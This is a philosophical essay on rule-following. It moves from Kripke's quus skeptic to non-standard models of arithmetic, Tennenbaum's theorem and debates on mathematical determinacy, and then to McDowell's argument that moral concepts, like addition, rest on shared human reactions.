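Jones gets 125, but the recount doesn't prove him right about the sum, because he would not have changed his mind about it if he had got 124. He would have looked under the bench for a missing bolt. Wittgenstein says the same about apples: if two apples and two more come to three, we conclude that one must have gone, not that 2 + 2 is sometimes 3. The recount checks whether the traders counted properly, whether any bolts got lost, and whether bolts can be added in this way. Some things can't be. One drop of water and another make one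 drop, and, as Schroeder notes, a quart of alcohol and a quart of water make less than two quarts. Nobody takes these as counterexamples to 1 + 1 = 2, but if nearly everything behaved like them, addition would have few uses.

The recount also gives Jones evidence about the visitor. If the visitor counts 125 bolts and corrects her answer of 5, she meant plus and made a mistake. If she counts 125 but stands by her answer ("Of course there are 125 bolts, and 68 + 57 is 5"), she isn't using "+" to say how many bolts there will be. She may well mean quus, and she and Jones agree about the bolts in the bin. If she gives a different number each time she counts and accepts them all, Jones has little reason to think she is following any rule.

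She might also count 125 and insist that 120 extra bolts have appeared from nowhere. This is the best case for saying that she means plus and rejects 125 as the sum, because she treats her sum as Jones treats his and concludes that the number of bolts has changed when the count doesn't match. She and Jones now disagree about something they can investigate. If they mark each bolt with paint before tipping out the crates, every bolt in the bin will have paint on it. If she then says that the paint appeared from nowhere too, Jones will start to doubt that he understands what she believes about bolts, as Davidson would lead him to expect.

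The skeptic can reply that when the visitor recounts the bin and announces 5, she means quount by "count", so for her the bolts do come to 5. Jones can then buy the whole bin from her for 5 coins, tip the bolts back into the two crates, and sell them to her for 68 and 57 coins, a profit of 120. If she lets him do this all afternoon, she is like the wood merchants, and is paying for something other than the number of bolts. If she refuses, she seems to care how many bolts there are, and Jones can show her how many without using number words, by dropping the bolts one at a time into a board with 125 holes until every hole is full.

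The skeptic will say that by "every hole" the visitor may mean something that has matched our phrase only in the cases so far, and that even if she passes this test, she may still answer differently from us about crates bigger than any she and Jones have traded. He is right that no number of recounts rules this out. But he could say the same about Smith, who grew up next door to Jones and has bought bolts from him for years. If the visitor trades as Smith does, Jones has the same kind of reason to think she means plus as he has to think Smith does.

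## Whether two minds can be sure they mean the same numbers

Suppose the skeptic gives up on quus, and Jones and the visitor agree on every sum that either of them can write down. They could still mean different things by "every number". Jones thinks that if he starts at 0 and keeps adding 1, he will eventually reach any number. The visitor's numbers might include all of Jones's and also others that she could never reach by counting. Nobody could write these extra numbers in digits, so they would never come up in a sum, and the two could trade bolts for a lifetime without noticing the difference. Logicians have proved that such number series exist and satisfy the usual axioms of arithmetic.

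### Numbers that come after all the others

The usual axioms, known as the Peano axioms, describe the numbers in terms of 0 and the successor of a number, which is the next one along:

- 0 is a number.
- Every number has a successor, which is also a number.
- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- If 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with that property has it too, then every number has it.

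The last axiom, the principle of induction, seems to exclude the visitor's extra numbers. Being reachable by counting from 0 is a property that 0 has, and if a number has it, so does its successor. By induction, every number has it.

This argument works only if induction applies to that property. Logicians often use the first-order version of the axioms because its rules of proof are so well understood. This version also has axioms for addition and multiplication, and its induction covers only properties that can be defined using 0, successor, addition, multiplication and logical words such as "not" and "every number". "Is even" is one of these properties, but "can be reached by counting" is not. Defining it as "0, or the successor of 0, or the successor of that, and so on" fails because "and so on" is not one of the allowed terms, and without it the definition would never end.

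We can show that the first-order axioms allow extra numbers by adding a new name, c, and assuming that c is not 0, c is not 1, c is not 2, and so on for ever. Nobody can derive a contradiction from the axioms and these assumptions, because a proof has a finite number of lines and so can use only some of the assumptions. If it uses those up to "c is not 1,000,000", for example, they are all true when c is 1,000,001. Kurt Gödel proved that if nobody can derive a contradiction from a set of first-order sentences, some structure makes them all true. In the structure that makes these sentences true, c is a non-standard number, which comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the other standard numbers. It has successors c + 1, c + 2 and so on, and predecessors c − 1, c − 2 and so on, which go down for ever without reaching 0.

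Ordinary sums come out the same in this structure, so 68 + 57 is still 125, but general claims may come out differently. Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers, so that anyone can check by calculation whether a given number codes a proof. Consider the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the first-order axioms. Jones and the visitor can test any number they can write down, and they will always agree. But Gödel proved that if the axioms are consistent, they don't prove this general claim. So in some structure the axioms are true and the claim is false, because a non-standard number counts as coding such a proof. If the visitor's "every number" means every number in that structure, she will reject a claim that Jones accepts, but she won't be able to write down a counterexample.

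Some non-standard number series make exactly the same first-order sentences of arithmetic true as the standard series does, so two minds could mean different numbers and still agree on every such sentence.

### Kurt and Michael

The philosopher Charles Parsons proposed in 1990 that two speakers could prove that their numbers are alike. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen, 2022) discusses his argument, which concerns two people called Kurt and Michael. Each accepts the Peano axioms for what he calls numbers, and each has learned the other's words. Kurt first matches his numbers with Michael's. He pairs his 0 with Michael's 0, and whenever he has paired x with y, he pairs the successor of x with the successor of y.

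Kurt first shows that no two of his numbers have the same partner by applying his own induction to the property of not sharing a partner with any other of his numbers.

- His 0 has this property. Any other number of his is a successor, so its partner is a successor too, and Michael's 0 isn't a successor.
- Suppose that his number n has the property, and that the successor of n has the same partner as some number m. Then m isn't 0, so it is the successor of some number j. The partners of n and j have the same successor, and since different numbers have different successors in Michael's series, those partners are the same. So n and j are the same number, and m is just the successor of n.

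He then needs Michael's induction to show that none of Michael's numbers is left over. He applies it to the property of having a partner among Kurt's numbers. Michael's 0 has this property because it is paired with Kurt's 0. If one of Michael's numbers is paired with x, its successor is paired with the successor of x. So all of Michael's numbers have partners. The two series match perfectly, and if both men add and multiply by the usual rules, a claim about all numbers is true of one series exactly when it is true of the other.

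Suppose, however, that Michael refuses to apply induction to properties he can't define in his own vocabulary, such as "has a partner among Kurt's numbers". Kurt can then no longer complete the proof. Michael's series might go 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and later include extra numbers, such as c, that have no partners. Nothing Michael accepts rules this out. If Kurt refuses in the same way, the extra numbers could be in his series instead.

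Michael's refusal would be strange. People who learn induction don't learn a list of words it works for, and they readily use it with new words. Parsons therefore treats induction as open-ended, applying to any well-defined predicate that anyone may come to understand. If Michael understands what it is to have a partner in Kurt's series, he needs some reason to think that this property could pass from each number to the next and still not reach them all.

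The pairing is harder to justify than it looks. Maddy and Väänänen prove that if Kurt and Michael share each other's vocabulary and extend induction to it, they still can't show that their series match without a pairing. Parsons adds the pairing as a rule that gives a partner for 0 and then for each next number. But suppose Kurt's series includes c, which has infinitely many predecessors, and Michael's has only ordinary numbers. Then nothing in Michael's series can be c's partner. So when Kurt assumes that each of his numbers has a partner, he has already ruled out one way the series could differ. Maddy and Väänänen offer two first-order proofs that avoid this assumption, but in one Kurt needs a wider arithmetic that covers both series, and in the other he must already know that he and Michael are talking about the same objects. They conclude that Parsons hasn't yet achieved what he wanted.

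### Reinterpreting the proof

The German mathematician Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two series satisfying his axioms have the same structure. Logicians call such axioms categorical. His proof excludes non-standard numbers because it relies on induction for every property, or equivalently for every set of numbers. In *Structure and Categoricity* (2015), Button and Walsh describe how a skeptic can resist this by asking what "every set of numbers" covers. If it covers fewer sets than we thought, the set that would have excluded the non-standard number c may be missing. We can reply that we mean absolutely all the sets, but that phrase needs interpreting too, and someone who doubts that we can pick out the numbers won't believe that we can pick out all the sets of them.

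Parsons's proof avoids this problem to some extent, because Kurt and Michael carry it out in their own language without discussing what their words refer to. Button and Walsh think that, for the same reason, it can't refute the skeptic. If Kurt and Michael both have non-standard numbers, and Kurt's c is paired with a similar number in Michael's series, every line of the proof is still true. The proof therefore shows that their numbers are alike, but not that they are standard.

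If we only want to know whether two minds agree, being alike may be enough. Button and Walsh take this to be the best use of the argument. On their reading, Parsons answers the skeptic by insisting that he is entitled to use his own language without first interpreting it, and he needs the proof only to show that other people share his arithmetic. If Kurt and Michael share an arithmetic but disagree about one of its sentences, at least one of them is wrong.

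But the proof is about Michael's words as Kurt has adopted them, so Kurt can't be certain that it is about Michael. Hartry Field has questioned what entitles Kurt to assume that Michael will accept the words Kurt introduces and use induction on them. If Kurt asks, Michael can answer that he uses induction on any predicate at all, but the skeptic will then ask what Michael means by "any". Field and Stewart Shapiro also argue that open-ended induction amounts to much the same thing as talking about all sets of numbers, though Parsons denies this. It seems to me that Michael's answer, like his answers to sums, is good evidence of what he means but not proof.

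Some evidence also suggests that real people don't all have the attitude to induction that Parsons gives Kurt and Michael. Maddy and Väänänen describe experiments by Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez, who showed college students a picture proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One dot is a 1 × 1 square, three more dots make it 2 × 2, five more make it 3 × 3, and so on. The researchers concentrated on students who understood the claim and expected it to hold for the next few cases, and asked them whether it might fail for some large number. Only a third of the students with training in mathematical proof, and fewer than a tenth of the others, ruled this out. Nearly 40 percent of the untrained students thought a counterexample was plausible. One reason students gave was that it is "too hard to draw a million dots".

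Maddy and Väänänen think these students may conceive of the numbers differently, so that the rules can fail at very large ones. The students may also have missed that the picture was a proof and treated a few examples as evidence, in which case their caution was sensible. Maddy and Väänänen regard the results as preliminary. But if some people do think of numbers in the first way, they could agree with us on every sum they have ever done and still not accept the principle that Kurt's proof depends on.

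### Tennenbaum's theorem

A mind that can calculate might not need to check with other minds that it means the same numbers. In 1959 the American mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum announced a theorem that seems to connect calculation with the ordinary numbers. In *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, Hermes and Kirst state that the only countable model of Peano arithmetic with computable operations is the standard one. A model is a structure in which the axioms are true, and it is countable if we can list its members as first, second, third and so on.

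Suppose we list the members of a non-standard series. We can then describe addition by places on the list. For example, the 17th member plus the 203rd might be the 88th. Tennenbaum showed that no computer program can work out all these sums, whatever order we list the members in.

The proof, like the one in Peter Smith's notes *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2014), relies on a question that no program can always answer. Suppose all computer programs are numbered and each is run on its own number. Some will stop and print 0, some will stop and print 1, and the rest will print something else or run for ever. Suppose also that one program always stops and prints 0 or 1, and that it prints 1 for every program in the first group and 0 for every program in the second. If it prints 1 when run on its own number, it belongs to the second group, so it should have printed 0. If it prints 0, it belongs to the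 first group, so it should have printed 1. Therefore no such program exists.

A non-standard number can encode answers that no program can give. We pair the nth prime with the nth program. For any number k, we can then multiply together those of the first k primes whose programs print 0 within k steps. It follows from the axioms that this product exists for every k, so it exists when k is c, and we call it d. If a program prints 0, it does so after an ordinary number of steps, which is less than c, so its prime divides d. If a program prints 1, it never prints 0, so its prime does not divide d. We could therefore separate the two groups if we could tell which primes divide d.

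A program that could add in this series would let us do that. To find out whether 7 divides d, we would go through the list until we found a member for which seven copies add up to d or fall short of it by 1 to 6. The axioms imply that there is one, so the search would end. Since no program can separate the two groups, no program can add in this series.

In *Computational Structuralism* (2005), Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how people manage to mean the ordinary numbers. They argue that the intended models of arithmetic are systems of notation, such as decimal or binary numerals, on which we can compute and in which the Peano axioms are true. Earlier accounts of what Jones means by "+" had trouble with sums that he could never finish, but this one relies on his method of adding and the general principles he accepts. By Tennenbaum's theorem, any series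 that satisfies the axioms and has an addition we can compute has the same structure as the ordinary numbers. If the visitor accepts the axioms and can add her numerals by some procedure, then her numbers match Jones's even if they have never met.

### Whether "computable" can do the work

In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2012), Button and Smith reject this use of the theorem, arguing that if there was ever a problem about how we grasp the standard numbers, the theorem doesn't help with it. They imagine an exchange with Thoralf, which The Big Questions' *That Does Not Compute* (2012) summarises. Thoralf worries that he doesn't know which series is the real one, and we tell him that it is the one in which people can compute. He asks what a computation is, and we say that it is a finite series of steps. He asks what "finite" means, and we say that something is finite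 if we can measure it with a standard natural number. Thoralf then asks which numbers are the standard ones, which was his original question.

The circle matters because a non-standard mind could understand "computable" in a non-standard way. If she allows a program to stop after c steps, some programs that run forever by our standards will stop by hers, and she will call functions computable that we don't, including her own addition. She can agree with each step in the proof of Tennenbaum's theorem and conclude that her numbers are the standard ones. Walter Dean draws a similar conclusion in *Models and Computability* (2014). He argues that the theorem doesn't fix what our number words refer to, and suggests that some of our words about computation vary in meaning with the model.

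Button and Walsh find the same circularity in several other proposals. One is to add "there are finitely many" to our basic logical vocabulary and then require that every number have finitely many predecessors. Another is to allow infinitely long sentences, so that we can say that everything is 0, or the successor of 0, or the successor of that, and so on. Both exclude non-standard numbers, but only for someone who already understands "finitely many" or "and so on" as we do.

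Halbach and Horsten can reply that they were talking about calculating, not about the word "computable". In a later paper, *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, Horsten still holds that we single out the numbers by combining what we assert about them with our ability to compute. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) describe these as a "know-that" and a "know-how" component. Jones doesn't need a theory of computation to add, so the circle arises only when someone asks him to explain what he is doing, which makes it less obviously vicious. But the reply brings back Blackburn's problem of what makes Jones's method one that works for numerals of every finite length, and Tennenbaum's theorem doesn't solve that problem.

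The skeptic also has a problem, because we had to reason about proofs with a finite number of lines to show that the axioms have non-standard models. Button and Walsh report the objection that someone who uses this kind of logic already needs the idea of finiteness, so she "saws off the branch on which she sits" if she doubts that anyone grasps the numbers. This is a good reason not to believe that our numbers might be non-standard, but it doesn't explain how we came to mean the standard ones.

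### Warren and Waxman's challenge

In *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy* (2016), Jared Warren, whose dispositional account of "plus" we have met, and Daniel Waxman call a sentence determinate if it is definitely true or definitely false, given what its words mean. They argue that anyone who thinks all the sentences of arithmetic are determinate has to explain what makes them so.

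Either the world or our practice could settle whether each arithmetical sentence is true. Warren and Waxman rule out the world because they think abstract objects such as numbers can't help to explain how words get their meanings. They rule out our practice because human beings are part of nature and, they think, can't do anything that a computer couldn't in principle simulate. The arithmetic in our practice would then be a theory that a computer could generate. Gödel proved that any consistent theory of this kind, if it contains enough arithmetic, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical sentences. If nothing else settles those sentences, they are neither definitely true nor definitely false.

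Most of Warren and Waxman's argument is hard to fault if one accepts their view of nature. The weakest step is from what our practice can prove to what our words mean. They admit that a sentence doesn't become indeterminate just because the Peano axioms don't decide it. Someone who agrees with Boghossian that facts about thought are basic can say that Jones thinks of the ordinary numbers, and that this settles many sentences Jones could never prove. Lewis could say that the ordinary series is more natural than any with extra numbers. Warren and Waxman would object that the first answer leaves unexplained something that needs explaining, and probably that the second relies on abstract objects for its explanation.

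They also consider several replies that stay within their assumptions. One is that we could follow a rule that lets us conclude that every number has a property once we have shown it for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but nobody can go through infinitely many premises. They think open-ended induction has the same trouble as talk of all sets. Of the replies that appeal to the physical world, they think only Field's has any plausibility. He considers a series of events with a first and a last member, in which any two events are at least a second apart. If time is infinite but no two moments are infinitely far apart, such a series can be as long as you like but is always finite. Field uses these events to fix the meaning of "finitely many", then stipulates that every number has finitely many predecessors.

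If this works, it should help with agreement between minds, because Jones and the visitor live in the same universe and can refer to the same events. But it makes arithmetic depend on cosmology, and Field himself is uneasy about that. Parsons doubts that we could have such an exact idea of time unless we already had the idea of a finite number.

Another way to settle a general claim might be to check every number. A machine could in theory do this within a minute by testing 0 in half a minute, 1 in a quarter of a minute, 2 in an eighth, and so on. In a later paper, Warren and Waxman argue that such machines wouldn't help to explain why arithmetic is determinate.

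The most direct reply is Zachary Goodsell's *Arithmetic is Determinate* (2021). It proves that arithmetic is determinate, using a logic for reasoning about several things together and about what is possible or necessary. Goodsell adds that, in a sense, this holds even if only finitely many things exist. His proof gives anyone who accepts that logic a reason to accept his conclusion. But Warren and Waxman can ask what makes "some things" determinate, as they did with "all sets".

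A proof like Kurt's doesn't answer them either. Button and Walsh later showed that, for any sentence of arithmetic, one can prove that either it holds in every series satisfying the axioms or its negation does. *Mathematical determinacy and internal categoricity* argues that this doesn't prove that every sentence is determinate. Picollo and Waxman, in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, agree that results of this kind don't secure determinate truth values, even if they explain how we pick out a unique structure. "Either Tom is bald or he isn't" is true wherever we draw the line, although nothing may settle which side of it he is on. Similarly, the skeptic can say that the sentence holds in every series on one way of understanding "every", and that its negation does on another.

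Even if Warren and Waxman are right, Jones and the visitor may still mean the same thing. The claim about proofs of 0 = 1 might be unsettled for both of them, for the same reason. If she later adopted an axiom that made it false, and he adopted one that made it true, they would begin to use "every number" differently, but neither would have been wrong about what they both meant before.

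## Whether moral concepts depend more than arithmetic on shared reactions

Jones and Smith may never disagree about a sum, but they could easily disagree about whether an act is cruel. Even after agreeing about a hundred cruel acts, they might differ over a father who could have paid his son's fine but let the boy lose his summer wages instead. A natural explanation is that rules settle sums regardless of what anyone feels, whereas moral words follow our feelings, which vary. In two papers, McDowell rejects the claim about sums. He argues that adding also depends on how people are inclined to react, so this dependence is no special defect in moral words.

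### The demand for a formula

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts with a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. He treats this ability as knowledge. People tend to assume that she must then know a general principle from which, given the facts, she could deduce what to do. For example, if she knows that one should comfort friends in trouble and sees that a friend is in trouble, she could deduce that she should skip a party to talk to him.

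McDowell doubts that anyone could write such principles down. He follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. Sparing someone's feelings is usually kind, but it isn't right if it denies somebody else what she has a right to. However carefully a kind person drafted her code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything.

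If no formula covers everything she calls kind, many people would conclude that she isn't applying a single concept. They would doubt that she is going on in the same way when she calls the next act kind, and suspect that she is just announcing how she feels. McDowell thinks this worry comes from a prejudice that people can be consistent only if a principle they could state is guiding them. To undermine that prejudice, he turns to "add 2", where there obviously is such a principle.

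### Wheels and rails

When someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, we tend to picture her understanding as a mental mechanism that produces the right number every time unless it malfunctions. We also picture the rule as fixing every later step in advance, like rails, whether or not anyone ever takes those steps. On this view, to understand the rule is to have a mental mechanism that follows the steps the rule has fixed.

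McDowell first criticizes the idea that a mental mechanism guides a person who follows a rule. If someone told to keep adding 2 wrote 1004 after 1000, like Wittgenstein's pupil, and wouldn't admit to a slip, then the mechanism we imagined was never guiding her. So imagining it gave us no better reason to expect 1002 than we already had.

McDowell accepts our confidence that someone who has been adding 2 will write 1002 after 1000, and wants to change only our idea of what that confidence rests on. He imagines a man who writes 1002 and 1004 but feels cut off from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from reason. We are just as confident that this won't happen to us, and a mechanism that guaranteed the right numerals wouldn't rule out that feeling.

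McDowell thinks the confidence rests on something the American philosopher Stanley Cavell described in *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969). We learn words in some situations, and other people then expect us to use them in new ones. According to Cavell, "nothing insures that this projection will take place", and a book of rules wouldn't insure it either. We mostly extend words in the same way because we share interests, feelings, a sense of humor, and a sense of what is similar to what and of what counts as a rebuke. Cavell calls this "the whirl of organism" and finds it terrifying that human speech rests on nothing more.

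McDowell compares the terror to vertigo. We fear that mathematics isn't objective if only our shared nature makes us continue a series in the same way, so we hold on to the picture of rules as rails, which he calls "a consoling myth". People can still prove things without that picture. Someone who knows how to continue a series by adding 2, and sees that she has reached 1000, can deduce that 1002 comes next. But the deduction will convince only someone who shares our sense of what counts as taking the same step again.

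### "But don't you see?"

McDowell then returns to words like "kind", which have what he calls hard cases, where people disagree about whether the word applies and argument doesn't settle the disagreement. When Smith runs out of arguments about the father, she may say to Jones, "But don't you see?"

Someone who believes in the rails will see only two possibilities. Smith may have a formula for cruelty that she hasn't yet put into words. If she found the words, her argument would be as good as a proof, and if Jones still rejected the formula, he would just be using "cruel" differently. If she has no formula, there is nothing for Jones to see, and Smith is deciding what to say rather than getting something right.

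McDowell thinks this choice seems forced only if we suppose that proofs convince people without any help from shared reactions. He argues that a proof depends on shared reactions as much as an appeal like "don't you see?" does, though less obviously. So the lack of a formula for "cruel" doesn't show that Smith is failing to apply a concept, or that she can't be right about the father.

A hidden formula wouldn't explain how children learn moral words either. A parent calls a few acts unkind and says a little about why, and the child goes on to judge cases that nobody mentioned. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but it would be at least as remarkable if the child had guessed a complete formula from the same few examples.

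After saying "don't you see?", Smith can still describe the father's act in a way that shows what it was like for the boy, or remind Jones why we bother to call things cruel. Such arguments never force anyone to agree, but McDowell counts them as appeals to reason.

### What the comparison with sums leaves open

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks morals can't be objective because there is no formula for them. But McDowell concedes in a footnote that mathematics has no hard cases, and calls this a significant fact. In morals, he says, people only partly share the "whirl of organism", the reactions that agreement depends on. So someone could accept his whole argument and still think moral agreement is more fragile than agreement on sums, because both depend on shared reactions and people have fewer of these in common in morals.

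There is another difference, which comes from how addition is built up. Two lines are enough to define it:

x + 0 = x

x + (the number after y) = the number after (x + y)

Anyone who can count up by one can use these lines to work out any sum, given time. The skeptic will ask what we mean by "the number after", and McDowell is right that each use of that phrase requires a shared sense of how to go on. But each use requires the same small reaction, so Jones and Smith don't need a new one for 68 + 57. Nobody has found a few simple steps that would settle whether the father was cruel, and if McDowell is right that no formula can, Jones and Smith must judge each case afresh.

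McDowell's claim is also limited to people who already have a moral outlook. He argues that they can apply its concepts correctly or incorrectly, but leaves open whether the outlook itself is the right one.

Some philosophers worry that the argument makes arithmetic depend too much on us. Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, describes McDowell as looking for a position between two extremes. On one, our reaction to a case makes it true that the rule requires a certain answer. On the other, reality settles what the rule requires, which is simply the most natural way to carry on. Dodd thinks McDowell ends up too close to the first. If so, McDowell has shown that arithmetic and morals are alike only by making arithmetic depend on us in a way few mathematicians would accept. McDowell would say that a human upbringing lets us see what the rule requires and doesn't create the requirement.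 But it is difficult for him to say what we see, because he rejects the idea that rules are like rails that fix every answer in advance.

Cora Diamond, in *Wittgenstein, Mathematics, and Ethics* (1996), objects to using Wittgenstein to make moral statements look more like descriptions. Her main target is Sabina Lovibond, who argued from Wittgenstein's view of language that moral statements describe reality in as good a sense as any others. Diamond thinks this overlooks differences between kinds of statements that interested Wittgenstein. In his 1939 lectures on mathematics, he suggested that "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't correspond to reality as a report about a sofa does. To say that a reality corresponds to it is more like saying that we have a use for it. Diamond thinks we should likewise look at how people use moral thoughts, which needn't contain any moral words. A novelist can change a reader's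 mind about a father without calling him cruel. If Diamond is right, how we apply the word "cruel" is only part of what people share, or fail to share, in morals.

### An outsider who tries to predict the next use

McDowell's second paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), uses the same ideas against non-cognitivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes and don't state facts. On the version McDowell attacks, which is close to R. M. Hare's, someone who calls an act courageous notices a feature that the act would have whatever anyone felt about it, and separately approves of that feature.

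Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes a tribe invented by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Its members call an act "gopa" if it is the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. We could learn to recognise gopa acts perfectly well while finding them horrible.

McDowell doubts that all moral words are like "gopa". Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, explains why using the example of an outside observer called Theo. Theo watches a community that admires courage, but he doesn't share its admiration or try to make sense of it. If courage were a separate feature with approval added, Theo could in principle find the feature and predict which new acts people would call courageous. McDowell finds it implausible that Theo could always do this.

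Suppose Theo defines courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. Croom points out that a man might show plenty of determination by slapping crying babies until he can read in peace, but nobody would call him courageous. Theo could add that the act mustn't be foolish or contemptible, but then he would have to evaluate acts to apply his definition.

The underlying claim, which philosophers call shapelessness, is that what falls under a moral word has nothing in common that can be stated in non-moral terms. Väyrynen quotes two of its defenders in *Shapelessness in Context*. Margaret Little observes that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease a sensitive person or forget to invite someone to a party, though it isn't cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap. Simon Kirchin considers a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing might be cruel, or it might be kind if her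 teeth are at risk, but even then it might be kinder to share the chocolate if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks the list of relevant facts could go on indefinitely.

McDowell accepts supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. But he argues that the non-moral descriptions of all the cruel acts could still form a list with no pattern that Theo could see. If a rule needed rails, "cruel" would then have no rule. McDowell has argued that no rule needs rails, so he can say that people apply "cruel" correctly even if the list has no such pattern.

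Hare disagreed because he thought a hard-bitten person who didn't value kindness could still recognise the qualities other people call kind, and could predict what they would say about someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg replies that Hare simply assumes people can recognise these qualities without evaluating them, which McDowell denies. But Blomberg admits that both sides rely mostly on intuitions about what Theo could do.

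### A reaction can pick out a ragged class

Blackburn (1981), in *Reply: Rule-Following and Moral Realism*, grants that Theo may fail but doesn't think this helps McDowell. He sees no reason to expect the things that provoke a particular human reaction to share a feature. "Funny" is one of the words he later called shapeless. People laugh at puns, at a dignified man slipping on ice and at a bishop who gets hiccups during a sermon, and these may have nothing in common except that they make us laugh. Few people would conclude that laughter detects a special property in the world. A complicated animal can react in the same way to things that are otherwise unalike. A non-cognitivist might therefore expect moral terms to be shapeless, so their shapelessness isn't evidence that moral judgments state facts.

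Blackburn still has to explain what it is to be consistent about cruelty if there is no single feature to track. He suggests that we worry when we react differently to two acts and can't point to a difference between them, but we don't demand that everything we condemn be of one kind. This seems right as a description of how people argue, but the standard is easy to meet because any two acts differ in some way. If Jones condemns one father and excuses another because the second lives in a different street, he has found a difference, and we will tell him that it doesn't matter. Blackburn has to rely on moral judgment again to say which differences matter. He is happy to do that, but Theo can't, because he has no moral judgments of this kind.

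Blackburn thinks most moral words have a more regular pattern of use than "funny". For example, we usually call people courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others. He expects a community to prefer words like this because they are easier to teach.

### What a finite learner has to pick up

Some philosophers reject shapelessness altogether. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with a case in which we hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to do it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first judgment. We based each of these judgments on non-moral information.

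We learned the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and we can apply them to acts we have never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common, because a finite mind can't memorise an endless list. They conclude that there must be a pattern for learners to pick up. They also rely on what they regard as a platitude, that a word applies to things because of how those things are. If "cruel" applies to kicking dogs and to teasing sensitive people, something about both acts should make it apply.

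McDowell can reply that there is a pattern, which is cruelty. Children learn to see that acts are alike in being cruel, just as they learn to see that a face is sad, and they needn't be able to see the likeness in any other terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can ask how a child could learn to recognize this moral likeness from what she sees and hears if the acts aren't alike in any other way. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and Predication Supervenience*, concludes that their argument from the platitude doesn't defeat shapelessness.

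Jonathan Dancy, who also defends shapelessness, has appealed to models of the mind as a network of simple connected units. Blomberg reports that Dancy thinks these models show that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. But if a network learns to sort new acts as we do, the obvious explanation is that it has picked up a pattern too complicated to put into a sentence. Väyrynen points out that shapelessness is meant as a claim about what is possible in principle, so even a very complicated pattern would refute it. Dancy's networks therefore seem to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith at least as much as him.

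The existence of a pattern doesn't by itself help Theo, because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many patterns, as quus shows. A child learning the word "cruel" has to pick up the same pattern other people did, and she can do this if she finds the same things similar as they do. Theo has the same examples, but if he doesn't find the same things similar, he may settle on a different pattern that fits all of them and misjudge the next act. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith may be right that there is a pattern in the acts we call cruel, and McDowell may still be right that Theo couldn't find it without an idea of why people care about cruelty.

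### Horses, pain and other ordinary words

Väyrynen thinks that philosophers have made too much of shapelessness. He separates two claims. The first is that the *meaning* of a moral word doesn't include any non-moral feature that all its instances share. The second is that the instances don't share any such feature. People used the word "water" for thousands of years without having any chemistry in mind, but samples of water do share a chemistry. Similarly, a crude hedonist could say that all good things are pleasant, and that we discover this by inquiry and not by thinking about what "good" means. Lang and Miller both accuse McDowell of conflating the two claims. Rule-following arguments might support the first, but Väyrynen doesn't think they support the second, which is the one that conflicts with the hedonist's view.

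He also doubts that moral words are special in this respect. It is hard to define "horse" or "red" without using those words or something close to them. We also can't easily say what all painful experiences have in common except that they are painful. Biologists classify parts of organisms by what they do and how they develop, and the same part can develop even when the underlying genes differ. If an outsider can't predict our use of "painful" without grasping the idea of pain, we shouldn't draw conclusions about ethics from an outsider's failure to predict our use of "cruel".

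Väyrynen considers the reply that McDowell would welcome this, since McDowell thinks we can't grasp even the rule for a number series from outside the practice. Väyrynen answers that shapelessness still has no particular connection with realism, because someone who denies that there are moral facts can accept that moral words apply to shapeless classes.

Gerald Lang (2001) argues that the rule-following considerations make no difference to debates about the nature of morals. One of his reasons is that past use of a word never guarantees how it will be used next. Even if all the acts people have called courageous share a non-moral feature, someone could learn that feature and still apply the word wrongly to the next act. They could go wrong about "+" in the same way, so their failure with a moral word doesn't show that its descriptive part and the attitude it expresses are inseparable.

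Croom objects that McDowell was talking about what would be possible *in principle* if the two parts were separable. But Lang can reply that Wittgenstein's point also holds in principle, and Croom doesn't explain why it wouldn't. Lang seems right that we can't use an argument about all words to decide which theory of moral words is correct. But this doesn't undermine the argument in *Virtue and Reason*, which requires only that words of every kind depend on shared reactions.

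### Martians without our feelings

Some philosophers think emotions are so important to moral judgment that creatures with different emotions couldn't grasp our moral concepts. In *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts* (2001), Jeremy Koons considers Martians whose emotions differ from ours, and sees no reason to believe that someone has to share our emotions to apply our concepts successfully. He adds that even if the Martians couldn't grasp our moral concepts, it wouldn't follow that moral truth is relative.

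McDowell doesn't think an outsider has to share our feelings either. He allows that people can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it is close enough to their own, so a lot depends on how different the Martian is. If she never feels pity but is distressed when someone breaks a treasured object, that feeling may help her imagine why we mind when someone humiliates a child. Croom distinguishes seeing that an act calls for some kind of evaluation from evaluating it as other people do. A Martian might manage the first without the second.

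J. E. J. Altham suggested that an outsider who had got this far could introduce a word for the same acts that expresses no approval or disapproval. Croom replies that the outsider would still have to imagine our outlook to apply that word to new cases.

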